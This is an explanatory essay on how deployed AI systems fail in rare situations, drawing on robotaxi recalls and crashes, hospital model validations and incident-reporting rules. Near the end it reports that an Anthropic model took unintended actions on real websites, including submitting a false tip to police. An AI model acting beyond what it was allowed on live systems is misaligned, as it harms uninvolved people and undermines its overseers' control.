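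The same sampling limit applies to estimating that last risk. Developers can drive in realistic conditions and count how often something new and dangerous happens, but if nothing does in n trials, they can only put an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate. The Good–Turing estimate can give the total probability of meeting an unseen kind of event, but not how dangerous the event would be. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard still assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before release.

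Whether developers can make a car safe by fixing the failures they see in testing depends on how the remaining hazards are distributed. Suppose one car has 10 unknown hazards, each of which causes a failure once in a million miles, and another has 10,000, each of which causes one once in a billion miles. Both cars fail once in 100,000 miles on average. Fixing ten hazards eliminates all of the first car's failures but only 0.1% of the second's. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a large number of rare hazards could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing ineffective.

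The second car also shows why judging hazards one at a time can be misleading. One failure per billion miles might seem acceptable for each hazard, even though the combined rate is not. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry tends to assess each hazard separately, while UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks. The sum can include only hazards that somebody has identified.

UL 4600 is built around the safety case and applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its current edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard lists many things for developers to consider but does not prescribe particular tests. For example, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of the standard required developers to report at least how often their object-detection software missed real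 objects and how often it detected objects that weren't there.

This flexibility lets the standard cover new technology, but it also leaves much to the developer. Koopman and Widen note that whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means in it. UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says its lists are not exhaustive. A vehicle can therefore conform to the standard and still have a hazard that appears in neither the lists nor the developer's safety case.

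UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the argument after release, using *safety performance indicators* calculated from fleet data. If a safety case assumes that cars detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away, an indicator could track how often they first detect one at a shorter distance. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) raises the question of whether a chosen set of indicators covers the whole safety case. Fleet data can reveal a false assumption far sooner than a small test fleet would, but by then the public is exposed to the risk. Because developers choose indicators for the problems they expect, an unforeseen hazard may also leave every indicator unchanged until it causes harm.

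## Failures of deployed systems on roads and in hospitals

Once a system is in public use, its failures appear in police reports, school-bus videos and regulatory filings. These records often describe an event in detail but seldom mention the training data. The developer may have thousands of examples of a scene that looks rare to a bystander, and an error in a strange scene can come from a badly chosen rule or a person's mistake.

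### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path.

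Much of what the NTSB found about the Uber crash concerned design. The software made no provision for pedestrians outside crossings, and it delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone, and the NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause. People rarely walk bicycles across a road away from a crossing, and the rarity of such scenes in training may have contributed to the software's changing labels for the pedestrian, but more training examples would not have removed the other causes.

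### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because one of its cars had driven around such a bus in Georgia. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to students who were getting off and then passed the extended stop sign. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

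Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and schools in Atlanta documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

That December Waymo filed a safety recall, a formal notice to the regulator that a product has a defect and will be fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect. Waymo's software has features that stop a car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the road. Waymo knew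 of 12 citations and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

This account gives no evidence that the training data had too few school buses. The car had already begun to yield to the bus, and Waymo's engineers had considered school buses when they designed the feature. Stopping for the bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible aims, but after the August release the software sometimes prioritized the wrong one. The new prediction method may have been less accurate in uncommon encounters, which would make rarity a contributing cause, but the report does not describe how Waymo trained it.

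Expansion to new cities might also have contributed, since Waymo opened its services in Austin and Atlanta only in 2025. But incidents are not necessarily most common where people report them. In one later Austin case, the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm, and the same violation could easily go unnoticed in a city without them.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said in December it believed its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, had asked Waymo whether it would stop driving when students were travelling.

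On 12 January 2026, an empty robotaxi running the fixed software came to another stopped school bus in Austin. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the robotaxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

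The handover worked roughly as it should until the person gave the wrong answer. The question suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the signals, possibly because its training data included too few like them. Alternatively, Waymo may have set it to request confirmation at every school bus. The immediate error was the person's, and the NTSB has not yet explained it. More training examples might have made the question unnecessary.

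On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not published the total. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

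The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the fix, and the period after the fix lasted about 50 weeks. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. Excluding 15 weeks of school holidays would raise the later rate to about 0.9, still less than half the earlier one. A proper comparison would divide the incidents by the number of stopped buses the cars met, but nobody has published that number.

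Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Waymo found the first event in the recall report through its own monitoring, and the car in that event got no citation.

### Flooded roads

Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the defect was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be impassable. Floods are a standard example of a rare driving condition, but the software had detected the water, so the fault lay at least partly in its response. Waymo's description fits two possible causes. Training could have included too few flooded roads for the software to be certain enough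 about the depth to stop, or someone could have set the threshold for stopping too high.

Waymo restricted driving in bad weather the same day and updated all the affected vehicles. Such restrictions are a form of abstention, because they keep the cars away from a situation instead of training them to handle it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, 13 of its cars entered freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs saying a ramp was closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

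Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. If it failed to recognise them, unfamiliar layouts of signs and cones are a plausible reason. If it recognised them but drove in to avoid something else, its priorities were wrong, as with the school buses. The update addressed both possibilities by improving recognition and changing the priorities. It also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

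Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The last three came three days after Waymo issued an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, as Wilkins (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes three cars that entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame that week, and the number and timing suggest they were the same three. In a separate incident, a Waymo car apparently tried to get around police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

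California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. To return to California's freeways, it will have to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

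On 19 November Waymo filed two more safety recalls. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The second followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars to address this problem on 6 November.

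Reports disagree about how many vehicles the November recalls cover. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, notes a press report of 3,871, while Rivers gives 4,488. The official June report gives exactly 3,871 and covers only Waymo's fifth-generation system. The November recalls also cover the sixth generation, so 4,488 is almost certainly right and the other report probably repeated the June figure. The numbers in successive recalls also give a rough idea of how fast the fleet has grown:

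| Safety recall | Situation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Roadway barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Freeway works | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes; officers directing traffic | 4,488 |

Waymo says that its cars enter closed lanes only in unusual circumstances. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* objects that freeway works "are not rare" and are part of everyday driving. Both can be true. If the fleet drove at least two million miles a week, as it did a year earlier, 11 entries in 40 days is at most about one per million miles. But the rate per closure matters more. At one entry per million miles, the cars would have handled 99% of closures correctly if they met one every 10,000 miles, but only 90% if they met one every 100,000 miles.

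The hand-signal collision is more likely to involve a rare combination, since officers and obstructions are each common but seldom matter at the same moment. The remedy might still have little to do with training examples, because a rule that the car stay stopped until it can see the officer again would cover the case.

Unfamiliar territory seems unlikely to explain the freeway failures, which happened in Phoenix and the Bay Area, where Waymo has driven for years. Its cars had also used California freeways long before the public rides began. The number of cars involved overstates the variety of the failures. Seven cars that drive through the same row of cones on one day are closer to one repeated failure than to seven separate ones, because they all run the same software.

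### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis, which share software, stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

In a blog post after the outage, Waymo said its cars were already designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that they should proceed. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road. Waymo said it would give the software information about power cuts so that the cars could cross such intersections more decisively.

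The system could handle one car at a dark traffic light, but it was rare for hundreds of cars to meet dark lights in the same few hours. Training on more pictures of dark lights might have reduced the number of requests to the remote team, but a larger team or a different rule about when to send requests would have helped too.

### A better average and a bad tail

Waymo's safety record is good on average. In September 2026 the company said its rate of serious crashes was 95% below that of human drivers, according to Rivers. In June it had claimed more than 170 million driverless miles and a 13-fold reduction (about 92%) in crashes with serious injuries or worse.

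A low crash rate is compatible with repeated failures of the same kind. Suppose that human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and robotaxis have one. Suppose also that robotaxis enter closed lanes once per million miles, ten times as often as people do, and that one entry in 1,000 leads to a serious crash:

| Per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Entries into closed lanes | 10 | 100 |
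| Serious crashes after such entries | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| All other serious crashes | 19.99 | 0.9 |
| All serious crashes | 20 | 1 |

The robotaxis are 95% safer than human drivers overall but ten times as dangerous around closed lanes. Fixing that fault completely would raise the overall figure only to 95.5%, so the company has little reason to hurry if it judges by the average. But road workers are far more exposed than other people to cars that enter closed lanes, and schoolchildren to cars that pass stopped school buses. A measure like worst-group accuracy is more relevant to them than the average.

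Crash rates also leave out failures that happen not to cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes. Those 11 entries are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even 11 independent entries without a collision would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision risk above about 24% per entry, and these were not independent, because at least three happened together.

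A crash is not necessarily a failure on a rare input. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Developers routinely simulate pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, and a careful human driver might also have hit the child. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the crash.

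Comparing these systems with people in the same situation would help separate these cases. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't give the rates. The human rate is not zero, since five other vehicles also passed the Austin bus in January.

### Testing hospital models at another site

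Researchers depend on somebody noticing a road incident, but they can look for a medical model's errors systematically because hospitals record what later happens to each patient. *External validation* tests a model on patients from a site that supplied none of its training data. Most such studies report the *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

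In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. The model trained on X-rays from both sites had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sites and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

Pneumonia was not a rare label overall, but it appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. Another network could tell which of the two sites an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the site was an easy shortcut. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A program that gave every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one would rank a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia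 73% of the time and tie them 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86 from the site alone.

Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was in the training images from each site. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the original sites. When it was ten times as common at one site, accuracy rose on the familiar sites but not in Indiana. This is unusually good evidence that a shortcut caused the gap in accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee later found the same kind of problem in networks for detecting COVID-19.

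### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes medical-record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine.

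Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It correctly flagged 183 patients, or 7% of all the sepsis cases, whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped.

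Part of the drop in the model's performance reflects a change in the definition of sepsis. Epic had trained the model to predict billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Rarity is a poorer explanation, because sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays. Epic objected that the hospital should have tuned the model before using it.

Another possible cause is that the model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as antibiotic orders. A 2024 University of Michigan study supports this. The model ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Using only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In 2022 Epic released a new version that relied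 less on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

### Retinopathy screening in Thailand and India

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored eye photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

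The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%, because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. The system was designed to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, which for some meant an unnecessary journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also lengthened queues.

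Dim photographs were probably less common in the training data than in these clinics, although the study didn't count them. The developers had designed the model to abstain on such photographs, and it did so rather than misread them. But it abstained too often, which burdened patients, so the failure lay partly in the choice of quality threshold.

Later results were much better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and had about the same false-alarm rate.

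*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant and colleagues, 2025) reports how the system performed in routine use at 45 sites in India. US ophthalmologists regraded the photographs of a random sample of about 1% of the patients screened over four and a half years. The system found 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly rated 96.4% of the other patients as not severe. Only about half of the patients it flagged as severe had severe disease, because such cases made up just 3.7% of the total. It still rated every severe case it missed as serious enough to refer to a clinic.

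These figures cover the 3,941 patients with usable photographs. The other 596, or 13% of the sample, had photographs too poor to grade. If poor photographs are more common among older patients or those with cataracts, the system serves those patients less well than its accuracy suggests.

### Incidents and validations as evidence

Validation studies count failures that nobody noticed at the time. A hospital is unlikely to have filed an incident report for each of the 1,709 sepsis patients who got no alert, because a late diagnosis looks the same whether or not software was supposed to prevent it. The studies also count the cases a model got right, so they give a failure rate. Waymo's records mostly lack a count of the situations its cars handled correctly, so outsiders cannot tell what fraction of closed lanes the cars mishandle.

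Incident records are better than validation studies at revealing circumstances that nobody thought to test. A validation on stored photographs would not have found the bright rooms in Thailand, and a test of single cars at dark traffic lights would not have found the queue for remote staff. Incident records can also include a developer's account of the internal fault, such as the conflict between stopping for a bus and keeping out of its way, but the developer chooses what to include and outsiders usually cannot check it. A validation study often shows only that accuracy fell, though Zech and colleagues could also investigate why because they controlled the training images.

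Neither kind of evidence measures performance well on patients with very rare conditions. The Indian sample contained 146 severe cases, but most likely no patient with any given condition that affects one in 10,000. A good average at a new hospital can also hide failures like those in the reversed subsets of chest X-rays.

Researchers can construct test cases that are rare or missing in real data. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues changed the vital signs in patient data to dangerous levels and checked whether models that predict deaths in hospital raised their risk scores. The models failed to detect about 66% of the critical conditions tested. Ordinary validation could miss this weakness because few patients in any hospital's records have readings that extreme. The artificial patients may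 not resemble real ones in every respect, and the test doesn't measure how often such patients arrive.

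## What developers disclose about failures

Much of what the public knows about robotaxi failures comes from mandatory company filings. These filings sometimes describe the situation in which a failure occurred, but they seldom show how often the system encounters that situation and almost never show whether its training covered it. Outsiders need all three pieces of information to judge whether the system failed because the situation was unfamiliar.

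### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and run until April 2028. They apply to companies that NHTSA has named. They cover automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it:

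| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage over $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

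The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including the press, even if it has not confirmed the details. A company that fails to report fully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes, and now they have five. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that its staff often did not follow up for several days and that most companies called about notable crashes anyway. It now estimates the annual paperwork at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319. Consumer Reports objected to another change, which ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only listed consequence was a tow. That change matters more for the study of rare failures than the longer deadline, which still produces useful reports, because crashes that nobody has to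 report may leave no public record.

Companies also differ in how many of their vehicles' crashes they hear about. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets closely, but most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, and some send little data back to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the data, warns that a manufacturer with better data recording may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

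### Counts without mileage

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the counts. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas since 2021. The differences between states mostly reflect where the cars drive, and are not evidence that California's roads are harder for them.

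Outsiders can estimate the missing mileage only roughly. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had driven about 800,000 miles and crashed at eight times the human rate. At one crash per 500,000 miles, human drivers would have had 1.6 crashes over that distance, so the robotaxis must have had about 13. That is so few crashes that, allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 times the human rate. The comparison is also unfair if the human figure leaves out minor collisions, such as scraping a post, which a robotaxi company has to report and most people would not.

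Even an accurate rate per mile would not show how often the cars mishandle a particular situation, such as a closed lane.

### What companies may withhold

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was within its *operational design domain* (the conditions the developer designed it for), and the written account of what happened. The last two are the most useful for studying distribution shift, because the account describes the situation and the design domain entry shows whether the developer considered the car prepared for it.

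For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every written account of its crashes, according to Electrek. Dan O'Dowd of the campaign group The Dawn Project told Fortune that Tesla was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is". All 17 accounts became public in May 2026. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, but found a few concerning. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving the car in at least two of the crashes.

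A crash under remote control may reveal a problem with the service, but it is not an error by the driving model. Anyone who had counted Tesla's reports without the written accounts would have blamed the software for crashes it did not cause, so keeping those accounts secret probably made the model look worse than it was.

### Failures without a crash

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Developers therefore don't have to report a car that passes a stopped school bus or drives into a closed lane if it doesn't hit anything.

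Two NHTSA investigations of Waymo show the difference this makes. NHTSA opened one within five days of a Waymo car striking a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a crash report filed under the order as the prompt. The first school-bus investigation began on 17 October 2025, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. Waymo had detected a case of the fault through its monitoring on 22 September, but NHTSA's investigation followed video footage from Atlanta.

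Reporting every traffic violation would produce many records of trivial errors, such as a car stopping slightly over a line or signalling late. A narrower rule could cover only violations that put particular groups at risk, such as schoolchildren and road workers. It would still miss errors that nobody recognises as violations.

### Safety recall filings

A safety recall filing usually explains more about the cause of a failure than a crash report does. The NHTSA document on Waymo's school-bus fault names the software release that introduced the problem, describes the software's mistaken decision and gives a dated history. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October 2025, and the company decided on 30 October to install a fix. It decided on 2 December to conduct a safety recall and filed the report on 10 December, more than three weeks after every affected car had received the fix.

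The filing gives much less evidence. It mentions "increased rates" of passing school buses but gives no figures. It reports that the fix was successfully validated but doesn't describe the tests, and it contains nothing about training data. The form's field for the cause is blank, although the description of the defect includes some information about the cause.

A filing can also show that training data had little to do with a failure. In October 2021 a test car from the Chinese company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. An investigation found that tiny rounding errors in the software had combined to look like an error in the car's position, and the driving system had shut itself down. The failure was very rare, but more training examples of dividers would not have prevented it.

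Regulators do not publish everything they receive. When NHTSA opened its second school-bus inquiry in November 2026, it cited "a large number of reported incidents" in its summary but gave no figure. Bot Mutiny, which read the full filing, found that NHTSA had marked both Waymo's count and the total as confidential. The only visible count was eight citations from the Austin school district, which had documented 19 violations. The two numbers may cover different periods or kinds of event, but the filing doesn't explain the difference.

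NHTSA treats conventional carmakers the same way. In an inquiry it opened in October 2026 into frozen rear-view cameras, it refers to "a redacted number" of failures that Ford had reported. But owners of ordinary cars also complain to NHTSA directly, which provides a second source. NHTSA cites 701 such complaints in an inquiry into Honda engines that fail to restart. Waymo owns all the cars covered by its school-bus recall, so any outside count depends on passengers, bystanders, schools and the police.

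### California's reports

California used to require companies testing automated vehicles to report every *disengagement*, when the system switched off after detecting a failure or a test driver took over for safety. Companies with permits for commercial service did not have to file these reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a replacement in April 2026. Companies must now report:

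- the miles their vehicles travel
- *immobilisations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
- system failures that prevent the software from driving reliably
- hard braking on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph, during testing only, with the type of object that the software believed it was braking for

The California DMV argued that the old reports contained too many routine events with no bearing on safety. The objection is reasonable, but disengagements also included cases in which a test driver took over because the car had misjudged an unusual scene. Such a misjudgement may not count as a system failure, because software can be wrong about what it sees without malfunctioning. The new reports could therefore be more relevant to safety in general and still omit some of the best evidence about unfamiliar situations.

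The definition of an immobilisation has a similar gap. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, but eventually finished their trips. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on by itself is not immobilised under the new rule, so many of those stops would not have appeared in the reports. When a stop qualifies, the company must state whether several of its cars stopped at the same time, which would help to identify shared failures.

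Police in California can also issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, gives the starting date as 1 July 2026, while the Assembly's paper gives 1 January. The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. This covers failures without a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus. But the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to forward the notice. The rules set no specific penalty for the traffic violation.

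### The Cruise case

A company's report on its own failure is useful only if it is complete. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software failed to detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

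The U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told NHTSA. On a video call the morning after the crash, employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that omitted the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, and it omitted the dragging again in another report ten days after the crash.

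Because the written reports omitted the dragging, they made the crash look mainly like a collision caused by a human driver. They left out the software's failure in a very unusual situation, where pulling over, normally a safe response, was the most harmful thing the car could do. That failure was the part of the crash that mattered most for other driverless cars.

Three authorities imposed penalties:

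| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine, under a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days |

CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to answer for incomplete information and misleading public comments. The commission's penalty was the largest it could impose, according to Carrier Management (2024). Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of a large carmaker. Losing its permit did far more damage. California revoked the permit after accusing Cruise of misrepresenting the crash, Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person in the car, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi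 service.

Under its settlement, Cruise had to give NHTSA its mileage, fleet size, summaries of important software updates, and citations and observed violations of traffic law. Cruise also corrected four reports on other crashes. NHTSA evidently considered the required information useful for judging a company's safety, yet its general order does not require other companies to report mileage, fleet size or violations when no crash has occurred.

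### Medical devices

US manufacturers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Unlike the crash order, this second duty covers some near-misses. But it is hard to apply to a model that is expected to make some errors. If a manufacturer specifies that its software finds 90% of tumours, one missed tumour is consistent with the specification, even if the software misses nearly every tumour of a rare type.

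Approval documents often do not show which patients a model was tested on. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) examined 692 devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not give the ages of the people studied. A hospital with many elderly patients often could not have told from these documents whether using the model on its own patients would involve a distribution shift.

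The agency can also approve a plan for future updates in advance. The manufacturer specifies what it may change, how it will test the new version and what results the version must achieve. It can then update the model within those limits without a new application. This lets the manufacturer add rare cases quickly, and it sets the standard for success before anyone sees the results. The tests can still miss harm to a rare group if the plan does not require separate results for that group.

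### General-purpose AI

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

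California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths and injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals or alters its weights, as well as some cases where a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028.

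Few ordinary tail failures would meet these definitions. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a rare disease and one patient is badly hurt. The EU definition could cover this if somebody traces the injury to the model and tells the developer, but the Californian one almost certainly would not. If a pharmacist notices the mistake in time, neither definition applies, even though the same error may reach the next patient.

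A reporting deadline also has no effect until the developer knows about the failure. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one of its models had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The EU and Californian duties both depend on what the developer has learned, so shorter deadlines would not have made Anthropic notice sooner.

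### Voluntary disclosure

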